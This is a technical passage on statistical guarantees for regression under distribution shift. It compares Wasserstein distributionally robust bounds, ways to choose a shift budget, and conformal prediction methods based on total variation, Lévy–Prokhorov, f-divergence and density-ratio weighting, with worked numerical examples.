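Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derive an interval for a fixed regressor that shows how the sampling radius would be used. The interval is the mean absolute residual plus or minus the radius times ‖(w, −1)‖\*. Its upper end is the largest mean absolute residual over the ball around P̂, and its lower end is the smallest, which comes from pulling residuals towards zero.

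Suppose the ten points are now a training sample, with a sampling radius of 0.03 and a shift of up to 0.02, for a total radius of 0.05. The mean absolute residual is 0.245, and the interval runs from 0.18 to 0.31. The lower end would reach zero at a radius of 0.196.

The interval can be calculated from the residuals and weights alone, and it remains valid when the weights were fitted to the same examples. But the confidence statement requires the ball to contain P, so it uses the slow radius, whose constants are unspecified. For 500 uniform examples with ten inputs, the interval would extend at least 0.26 on either side of the observed mean (unless cut off at zero), although the outcomes range only from 0 to 1.

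### Guarantees with a radius of order 1/√N

The worst-case mean loss over a ball around P̂ can exceed the mean loss under P even if the ball does not contain P. For a linear predictor, the worst-case mean loss equals the average loss on the examples plus the radius times ‖(w, −1)‖\*, so this added term only has to exceed the difference between the mean loss under P and the average loss on the examples. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average over 500 examples has a standard error of 0.0045. With a dual norm of 1.25, a radius of 0.011 is enough to cover three standard errors, regardless of the number of input variables.

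That calculation assumes the weights are chosen in advance. Trained weights depend on the examples, so a guarantee has to hold for all candidate weights at once, which requires further assumptions. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved such a result for linear predictors. Le and Malick (2024) proved one for continuous losses in general, including those of neural networks, in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*. Zhang and colleagues proved one for quantile regression in 2026.

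| Result | Scope | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues | Linear predictors, Lipschitz loss, type 1 | Light tails; data can take any values; weights from a bounded set; N above a threshold |
| Le and Malick | Continuous losses, general transport costs | Data and family of losses both compact; family not too complex; positive critical radius; N above a threshold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Linear quantile regression, every type p | A finite moment of some order above 2 |

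Each function in the family has an average transport cost for moving all of P's mass to places where that function's loss is largest. The critical radius in the second row is the smallest of these averages. In a ball around P with at least this radius, the problem is degenerate because the worst-case loss of some function in the family equals its maximum loss, and the bound is uninformative.

Wu and colleagues report guarantees of the same order for linear predictors with almost any risk measure, including the conditional value-at-risk behind ν-support vector regression. Zhang and colleagues caution that some such radii, including one in a theorem by Wu and colleagues, shrink much more slowly for larger p. The radius that Zhang and colleagues give is of order 1/√N for every p, up to a logarithmic factor.

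The constants in these results are too large for ordinary sample sizes. In Zhang and colleagues' formula for the radius, the factor multiplying 1/√N contains the term 360√(n+2), which is 1,247 with ten inputs, so a radius of 0.02 would require more than 3.8 billion examples. That figure is for the median (a = 0.5), where the check loss is half the absolute error, and other quantiles require more. If the largest loss, the complexity of the family, the critical radius and a further constant from the proof all equal 1, Le and Malick's theorem applies at 95% confidence only above 2.5 million examples, where the radius is about 0.18. These results explain why a small radius can be enough in practice, but a user with 500 examples cannot use them to choose a radius.

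For the mean loss of a linear predictor, the budget can account for a distribution shift of size μ by adding μ to a radius of order 1/√N. Moving from P to P′ raises the mean loss by at most μ‖(w, −1)‖\*, so the larger radius gives a valid bound under P′, even if the ball contains neither distribution. This argument fails for the probability of misprediction, which can jump when a residual changes slightly.

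### A distance suited to linear prediction

Another way to avoid the slow rate is to change the distance. In *The Distributionally Robust Prediction Error of the √LASSO and Related Estimators*, Montiel Olea, Rush and colleagues look for linear predictors with the best worst-case error, and they compare distributions only through the residuals of linear predictors. For each weight vector v, they take the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the distributions of y − v·u under P and under P′, and divide it by 1 + ‖v‖. Their distance is the largest value of this ratio over all v, a version of the max-sliced Wasserstein distance. Two distributions are close if every linear predictor has similarly distributed residuals under both.

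This distance is never larger than the ordinary one with a matching norm, so a ball of the same radius contains more distributions. The extra distributions do no harm, because the worst-case error is the same for both balls:

worst-case error = error on the centre + radius × (1 + ‖w‖).

The error here is the mean absolute residual for type 1 and the root mean squared residual for type 2. In the ten-point example, a type-1 radius of 0.02 raises the mean absolute residual from 0.245 to 0.28, as it does in an ordinary ball where the size of a move is its largest entry. Montiel Olea and colleagues also construct a distribution that attains the worst case by moving every example in one common direction, by an amount proportional to that example's residual.

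The larger ball captures P sooner. For bounded data, type 1 and the sum of the absolute weights as the norm, a ball around P̂ contains P with probability at least 1 − η if its radius is

(180√(n+2) + √(2 log(1/η))) × diameter / √N,

where the diameter is the largest distance between two possible data points. The number of inputs now affects only the constant. That constant is still large, at 626 for ten inputs and 95% confidence, so the radius is wider than the data themselves until N reaches about 390,000. A large-sample approximation replaces 626 by 1.36, which gives a radius of 6% of the diameter at N = 500, but it guarantees nothing for a particular N. For unbounded data, a similar result needs a finite moment of order above twice the type.

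Their main theorem adds the shift explicitly. If P′ is within μ of P in the new distance, then with high probability, for all weights at once,

error under P′ ≤ error on the examples + (sampling radius + μ)(1 + ‖w‖).

The definition of the distance has two consequences for support vector regression that the paper does not state. First, the ε-insensitive loss never changes by more than the residual does, so the type-1 inequality also holds for the mean loss. Second, the distribution of residuals under P′ is within (sampling radius + μ)(1 + ‖w‖) of the distribution of residuals on the examples. Applying the nearest-first plan to the sorted training residuals, with this distance as the budget, therefore bounds the misprediction probability. If the sampling radius and μ total 0.02 in the ten-point example, the budget for residuals is 0.035 and the bound is 0.375.

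For type 2 the radius shrinks only as N^(−1/4), so it was still large in simulations by Montiel Olea and colleagues. They used ten inputs, uniform between 0 and 10, and an outcome equal to the first input plus noise between −1 and 1. At N = 2,500 their formula gives a radius of 5.6, whereas the usual penalty for the square-root lasso is 0.32. With fewer than about 2,200 examples, the larger penalty sets every weight to zero. At 2,500 it gave a higher training error than the usual penalty but a lower error on test data from the worst-case distribution in their own theory, which is the shift the method is designed to protect against. The theoretical bound held with the larger penalty and failed with the usual one. The bound is loose, however, because the minimised training objective is a root mean squared error of about 11.4, and the outcomes range only from −1 to 11.

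### Nonlinear functions

Without a linear predictor, the number of inputs slows the rates again. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* studies neural networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most K, trained against a Wasserstein ball of radius δ. It bounds the excess error, meaning the gap between the trained network and the best function of a given smoothness. The loss must be Lipschitz and the outcome must have light tails. (The squared loss gets a separate analysis and a somewhat faster rate.)

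The bound has a term for sampling error, a term K^(−a/(n+1)) for what a network of limited steepness cannot represent, and a term δK for the adversary. Here a is the smoothness, and a = 1 corresponds roughly to functions with a bounded slope. If K grows with N at the rate the paper recommends, the excess error is at most of order

N^(−a/(2n+3a)) + δN^((n+1)/(2n+3a)),

apart from logarithms. With a = 1, halving the first term takes 32 times as many examples for one input and about 8 million times as many for ten.

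The second term grows with N if δ is fixed, as it would be for a real shift, so the recommended K suits a radius that shrinks as data accumulate. For a fixed shift, it is better to stop increasing K at the value that balances the last two terms of the original bound. The excess error is then of order δ^(a/(n+1+a)). With δ = 0.02 and a = 1, and ignoring constants, this is 0.27 for one input and 0.72 for ten.

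For any P′ within δ of P, the excess error under P′ is at most the excess worst-case error plus 4δ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. This bound supports the training method, but it doesn't certify the error of a particular trained predictor, because the best attainable error is unknown.

### What can supply μ for a shift

Paired measurements are the most direct source. If the user can measure the same cases in both settings, the pairs define a transport plan, and the average distance between them estimates the plan's expected distance. W(P, P′) is the smallest expected distance of any plan, so the expected distance for the pairs is a valid budget. Suppose an old and a new gauge measure the same 100 parts, and their readings differ by 0.015 on average with a standard deviation of 0.010. The standard error is 0.001, and μ = 0.017 is a reasonable upper limit at 95% confidence. This precision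 does not depend on the number of inputs. Pairing is not always possible, however. For example, Campi and colleagues could not match readings from separate flights.

The budget can be set from known instrument errors. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that their type-2 ball of radius δ, which uses the sum of the absolute weights as its norm, contains every distribution in which each variable has an added error of root mean square at most δ. The ball also covers independent multiplicative errors with mean one. For example, a gain error with a standard deviation of 2%, on an input whose root mean square is 5, counts as an added error of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. If ten inputs each have an error of 0.01 and the outcome is exact, the distance that defines their ball is at most 0.01, while the bound on the ordinary Euclidean distance is √10 × 0.01 = 0.032.

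A simulator with a documented error works the same way, provided the documentation covers the conditions of use. An average error measured in ordinary flight would understate μ for a predictor that engineers also use near a stall.

A sample from the new setting is of limited help in choosing a budget. If it includes outcomes, the user can count mispredictions directly, as Campi and colleagues did with the four later flights, and does not need a budget for that setting. An estimate of μ is then useful mainly as a guide to other settings that may differ by a similar amount. If the sample has inputs only, the distance between the input distributions is a lower bound on W(P, P′), because the outcomes may have moved too. An upper bound requires an assumption. For example, if the distribution of the outcome given the inputs is the same in both settings and moves by at most L per unit change in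 the inputs, the joint distance is at most 1 + L times the input distance.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues choose the radius for their classifiers by cross-validation, which holds out part of the training data. The held-out examples come from the same distribution as the rest, so cross-validation does not measure distribution shift.

When there is no basis for choosing a value of μ, the user can report the bound as a function of μ. In the earlier illustration with 500 examples and R = 0.05, the bound is 0.108 + 20μ. It reaches 0.2 at μ = 0.0046 and 1, where it becomes uninformative, at about μ = 0.045. The bound holds for all values of μ simultaneously with 99.99% confidence, because U(s) does not depend on μ. The person who deploys the predictor can then judge whether a shift of 0.0046 is plausible, which may be easier than naming the largest possible shift.

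### Bias in estimating the distance from samples

The Wasserstein distance between two samples is on average larger than the distance between the distributions they were drawn from. The type-1 distance is the most that the mean of a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can differ between two distributions. For two samples, the function that maximizes this difference also picks up chance differences between them, so the distance is positive even when both samples come from the same distribution.

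The error is in the safe direction, and bounded data allow a proper upper limit. If no two data points are more than B apart, replacing one of N examples changes the sample distance by at most B/N. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions of independent variables, then gives, with probability at least 1 − η for two independent samples of size N,

W(P, P′) ≤ sample distance + B√(log(1/η)/N).

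For N = 500, B = 1 and η = 0.01, the added term is 0.096. This term does not depend on the number of inputs, but the distance between the samples does. Transport must move every point in the new sample at least as far as its nearest neighbour in the old one, so the lower limits in the earlier table also apply to the expected distance between two samples from the same uniform distribution. With ten inputs and 500 examples in each sample, this expected distance is at least 0.26, so a true shift of 0.02 would be too small to detect.

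The distance between two random halves of the old sample shows how much of an estimate is noise, though it somewhat overstates the noise because the halves are smaller than the full samples. Subtracting the noise may give a better estimate of μ, but the result is no longer a guaranteed upper limit.

### Units and weights

The budget adds up movements of quantities that may have different units, so changing a unit changes what a given μ allows. In the ten-point example, if the user changes the input's unit but keeps μ = 0.02 and the Euclidean norm, the predictions stay the same because the weight changes to compensate.

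| Unit of the input | Weight w | Residual change per unit of movement | Worst-case risk | Worst-case mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times smaller | 0.0075 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| Original | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.325 | 0.035 |
| 100 times larger | 75 | 75.01 | 1 | 1.51 |

With the largest unit, a movement of 0.02 equals two of the original units, which is enough to push any point out of the band. With the smallest unit, moving the input adds little error for the budget it uses, so the adversary moves almost only the outcome.

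Dividing each variable by the size of its expected error removes the dependence on units. A distance of 1 then means one typical error, and μ is the average number of typical errors per case. The earlier conversion of the flight ellipsoids did this. Many users instead divide by the standard deviation, as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues did for the inputs of their ten standard datasets. That also puts the variables on a common scale, but the standard deviation measures how much a variable differs between cases rather than how much it may shift. The same 0.1-degree drift in a thermometer would count for more in a steady climate than in a variable one.

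The weight κ on the outcome also has to be chosen carefully. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues tried five values in tests on handwritten digits, where κ is the transport cost of changing a label. Accuracy was highest at κ = 0.25 for every radius, and clearly lower for much smaller or larger values. The test digits came from the same source as the training digits, so this value is the one that best prevented overfitting. A user who expects a shift would have to set κ based on how far outcomes are likely to move relative to inputs.

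## What other methods bound a band's error after a shift?

The transport bound requires one fact about the shift, the budget μ. Some users cannot quantify μ, and others know something more specific, such as which inputs have become more common. Several other methods bound the out-of-distribution risk, and most extend conformal prediction.

### Split conformal prediction

In split conformal prediction, the user fits a regression function to one part of the data and holds out n other examples as a calibration set. The score of an example is its absolute residual. To keep the misprediction probability at or below α, the user sets the band's half-width to the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With n = 500 and α = 0.1, k is 451.

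The new case must be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it is at most the 451st calibration score with probability at least 451/501, or 90.02%. This holds however the user obtained the regression function, so a user of support vector regression can keep w and b and replace γ with the new half-width.

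The 90% coverage (one minus the risk) is an average over calibration sets. With 500 examples and continuous scores, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a two-level guarantee, under which the band meets its target for all but a small fraction of calibration sets. The bound U(s) gives this stronger guarantee. To get 90% coverage with 99.99% confidence, someone using conformal prediction would need the 474th smallest score instead of the 451st.

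Long and colleagues also compare this correction with a Wasserstein ball around the calibration scores. Conformal prediction moves to a higher-ranked score, while the ball adds a fixed length to the score. If scores are sparse near the chosen rank, moving to a slightly higher rank can widen the band a lot, which a well-chosen length may avoid. But unlike the rank, a length with a guarantee depends on properties of the unknown distribution.

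### A limit on total variation

The total variation distance between P and P′ is the smallest fraction of mass that has to move to turn one into the other, whatever the length of the moves. If it is at most ρ, then

worst-case risk = min(1, risk under P + ρ).

The adversary moves a mass of ρ from inside the band to outside it. The distance moved does not matter, so in the ten-point example point 1 is as easy to move out as point 9, and ρ = 0.02 gives a worst-case risk of 0.12. Someone using conformal prediction can allow for this shift by aiming for a coverage of 1 − α + ρ on the old distribution. If ρ is α or more, no finite width is enough.

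Total variation works well for a shift that replaces a few cases and leaves the rest unchanged, but it gives a poor bound for a drifting sensor. If the sensor adds 0.02 to every outcome and no shifted point lands on an old one, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound places no limit on the band's error.

Barber, Candès and colleagues, in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), weight the calibration examples and bound the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total variation distances. If the data drift over time but recent examples resemble the next case, small weights on old examples keep this sum low. However, Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, call it impractical to estimate total variation without access to the densities.

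Total variation can also rank shifts wrongly. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One shift moves the top 5% of scores down to between 0.90 and 0.95, and another moves the top 4% down to between 0 and 0.04. Total variation is larger for the first shift, but for a band of half-width 0.9, the first leaves coverage at 90% while the second raises it to 94%. The Wasserstein distance ranks the two correctly for this band, at 0.0025 for the first shift and 0.0384 for the second.

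The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions of the scores, can give a tighter bound than total variation. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the total variation bound on lost coverage tends to 2, which is useless because coverage cannot fall by more than 1. Bounds based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance still give a band with 90% coverage in large samples.

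### Lévy–Prokhorov limits

A Lévy–Prokhorov limit lets every point move by up to ε and a fraction ρ of the mass move anywhere. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) shows that every such shift amounts to a type-∞ Wasserstein shift of at most ε followed by a total variation shift of at most ρ. The limit reduces to a pure total variation limit when ε = 0 and to the pointwise adversary's limit when ρ = 0.

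For a linear band, the worst case is simple to calculate. The adversary pushes every point outward by ε, then takes a mass of ρ from what is still inside and puts it outside:

worst-case risk = min(1, pointwise adversarial risk at radius ε + ρ).

This has the same form as the linking inequality. The proof of that inequality uses the fact that a budget of μ lets at most a fraction μ/R of the mass move farther than R, so every distribution in the Wasserstein ball meets the Lévy–Prokhorov limit with ε = R and ρ = μ/R. The linking inequality gives the exact worst case over all distributions that meet this limit. Its slack over the Wasserstein ball comes entirely from distributions outside the ball, such as those in which a fraction μ/R of the mass moves a distance of 1000R.

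A Lévy–Prokhorov limit does not generally imply a transport budget, because the fraction ρ of the probability mass may move any distance. If no two data points can be more than B apart, a budget of ε + ρB covers every shift the limit allows.

The table compares the limits for three shifts of the ten-point distribution. In each case, the limit is just large enough to allow the shift. The table's values are calculations from the formulas, not published results.

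| Shift | Transport budget | Total variation | Lévy–Prokhorov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome rises by 0.02 | μ = 0.02, risk at most 0.325 | ρ = 1, risk at most 1 | ε = 0.02, ρ = 0, risk at most 0.10 |
| 1% of the mass moves a distance of 2, the rest stays | μ = 0.02, risk at most 0.325 | ρ = 0.01, risk at most 0.11 | ε = 0, ρ = 0.01, risk at most 0.11 |
| 1% moves a distance of 2, the rest moves 0.02 | μ = 0.04, risk at most 0.44 | ρ = 1, risk at most 1 | ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.01, risk at most 0.11 |

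The Lévy–Prokhorov bound is the lowest or tied for lowest in every row, but the user must know two numbers to use it. A user who knows only the average movement cannot tell the first two rows apart and has to accept the 0.325 bound.

Aolaritei and colleagues turn the limit into a conformal band. The user needs a calibration set, values for ε and ρ, and a Lipschitz constant for the score, which for a linear predictor is ‖(w, −1)‖\*. The half-width is the calibration score at level 1 − α + ρ plus ε‖(w, −1)‖\*. Their main theorem guarantees a coverage, averaged over calibration sets, of at least

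⌈n(1 − α + ρ)⌉/(n + 1) − ρ,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This can fall slightly short of 1 − α, so a corollary raises the level a little. With n = 500, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02, the corollary selects the 462nd score, although the theorem shows that the 461st already suffices.

Setting ε = R and ρ = μ/R in the same procedure gives a conformal band for a transport budget μ. For example, μ = 0.001 and R = 0.05 give ρ = 0.02. A user with 500 calibration examples and w = 0.75 would then take the 462nd score and add 1.25 × 0.05 = 0.0625 to it.

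Held-out data can also assess a band without changing it. If 24 of 500 held-out examples are outside the band or within 0.05 of its edge, adding μ/R to the binomial limit of 0.094 bounds the band's error after the shift by 0.114, with 99.99% confidence. The corresponding bound from the training data and the adversarial complexity was 0.128. This small improvement requires holding out 500 examples that the user could have trained on.

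Aolaritei and colleagues tested only image classification, so their experiments provide no evidence on the width of regression bands. On two datasets, they added random noise to the pixels and changed between 1% and 5% of the labels. Over 30 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the noise grew, while the robust sets kept their 90% target. The estimated Lipschitz constant was too loose to be useful, so the researchers set it to 2, which worked but is unproven. A linear band avoids this problem because its constant is known exactly.

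The third dataset consists of wildlife photographs, with a real shift from the original cameras to cameras in new places. The smallest prediction sets that reached 90% coverage contained about 7 of the 182 possible classes. Finding the values of ε and ρ for these sets required labelled photographs from the new cameras, so the experiment does not test whether a user could have chosen those values in advance.

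### Distances between score distributions

Xu and colleagues use their bound √(2LW) to design a training method. They split W, the distance between the old and new score distributions, into a part due to new inputs and a part due to a new relationship between inputs and outcomes. Reweighting the calibration scores removes the part due to the inputs, and training reduces the other part.

The method uses labelled data from several sources, such as traffic sensors on different roads, and assumes that the new distribution is an unknown mixture of the source distributions. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a constant times a sum of Wasserstein distances. For each source, the sum includes the distance between that source's residual sizes and the reweighted calibration scores. The user also needs a calibration set and a sample of new inputs, but not the outcomes for those inputs.

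They tested the method on six regression datasets, one on aircraft noise, three on traffic speed and two on the spread of influenza-like illness. Actual coverage missed the target by 3.2 percentage points on average, over targets from 10% to 90%. The bands were 37% narrower than those of a method that guarantees coverage for every mixture. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction gave even narrower bands, but their coverage varied more around the target.

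The 3.2 points are a measured average, and the guarantee is weaker. For large calibration sets, the misprediction probability is at most α plus the largest coverage gap on any single source. When Xu and colleagues matched the worst-case method to this weaker guarantee, the width advantage of their own bands shrank to 26.9% on average. Their bands were narrower on four datasets, about the same on one traffic dataset and wider on the aircraft noise data. They attribute the poor results on aircraft noise to errors in estimating densities from five inputs and only 500 calibration examples.

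The Wasserstein distance predicted the loss of coverage well. Its rank correlation with the average coverage gap was between 0.57 and 0.90, higher than total variation's on five of the six datasets.

Averaging over target levels also makes the bound grow in proportion to W rather than √W. Correia and Louizos prove that the coverage gap, averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, is at most LW. If the old scores are evenly spread from 0 to 0.5, their density L is 2, and for W = 0.025 the average gap is at most 0.05. At a single level the gap can reach √(2LW) = √(2 × 2 × 0.025) ≈ 0.32. A shift can cause a gap this large only by concentrating mass near one edge, which leaves coverage at most other band widths nearly unchanged. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a user who has already fixed the width.

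### Methods based on density ratios

Some methods describe the shift by the density ratio, which is how many times more likely a data point is under P′ than under P. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, in *Robust Validation* (2020), put an upper limit on an f-divergence, a family of measures computed from this ratio. One member, the chi-squared divergence, is the average under P of (ratio − 1)². If it is at most ρ, a risk of r can rise to

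r + √(ρ r(1 − r)),

or to 1 if this is larger. In the ten-point example, a limit of 0.01 lets the risk rise from 0.1 to 0.13. If r is zero, it stays at zero for any limit, even if a small drift would push every point out.

*Robust Validation* reports tests on nine regression datasets with artificially reweighted cases, assuming a divergence limit of 0.01. On five of them, ordinary conformal prediction fell below its target coverage and the robust version stayed above it. The reported divergences on these five ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, all above the assumed limit, so the theorem alone does not explain the robust version's success. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats a change in the inputs separately from a change in the outcomes given the inputs, which can make the bands narrower.

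Weighted conformal prediction replaces the limit with the ratio itself. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), assume that the distribution of the inputs changes while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays the same. Let v(u) be the density ratio of the inputs at u. For a new input u, calibration score i gets the weight

v(uᵢ) / (v(u₁) + … + v(uₙ) + v(u)),

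and the remaining weight goes to an infinite score that stands for the new case. The half-width is the 1 − α quantile of this weighted distribution. If the ratio is correct, the misprediction probability is at most α on average, however large the shift.

The band's width depends on the new input and can be infinite. Suppose the 500 calibration ratios add up to 500 and α = 0.1. For an input that has become 60 times more common, the infinite score has a weight of 60/560, or 10.7%, which is more than α, so the band is infinitely wide.

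Weighting also makes coverage more variable, because a few examples carry much of the weight. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this as a smaller effective sample. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as (sum of the ratios)² divided by the sum of their squares. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the ratio is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 elsewhere, which implies that the region holds roughly 0.05% of the old inputs and 1% of the new ones. By the rule of thumb, 500 examples would give an effective sample size of about 417. In bounds that scale with the largest ratio, the effective size would be only 24. The same paper raises the quantile level to obtain a two-level guarantee and extends the analysis to estimated ratios.

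The weights and their refinements do not help with the drifting sensor. The outcomes have moved, but the inputs have the same distribution as before, so every ratio is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. A transport budget covers this case, but it cannot use exact knowledge about which inputs have become more common.

### The methods compared

In the table, "on average" means that the probability includes the draw of the calibration set.

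| Method | What the user must know about the shift | Held-out data | Guarantee | Effect on the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport bound of Campi and colleagues | Budget μ | No | Risk at most U(s) + μ/R, with confidence 1 − β | Assessed only |
| Split conformal prediction | New cases are exchangeable with old ones | Yes | Risk at most α on average | New width |
| Total variation limit | Fraction ρ that may change | Yes | Risk at most α on average | New width |
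| Lévy–Prokhorov limit | Small-move limit ε and fraction ρ | Yes | Risk at most α on average | New width |
| f-divergence limit | Upper limit on the divergence | Yes | Risk at most α on average | New width |
| Wasserstein-regularised conformal prediction | New distribution is a mixture of known sources; sample of new inputs | Yes | Risk at most α plus the largest gap on any source, for large calibration sets | New function and width |
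| Weighted conformal prediction | Density ratio of the inputs; outcomes given inputs unchanged | Yes | Risk at most α on average | New width for each input |
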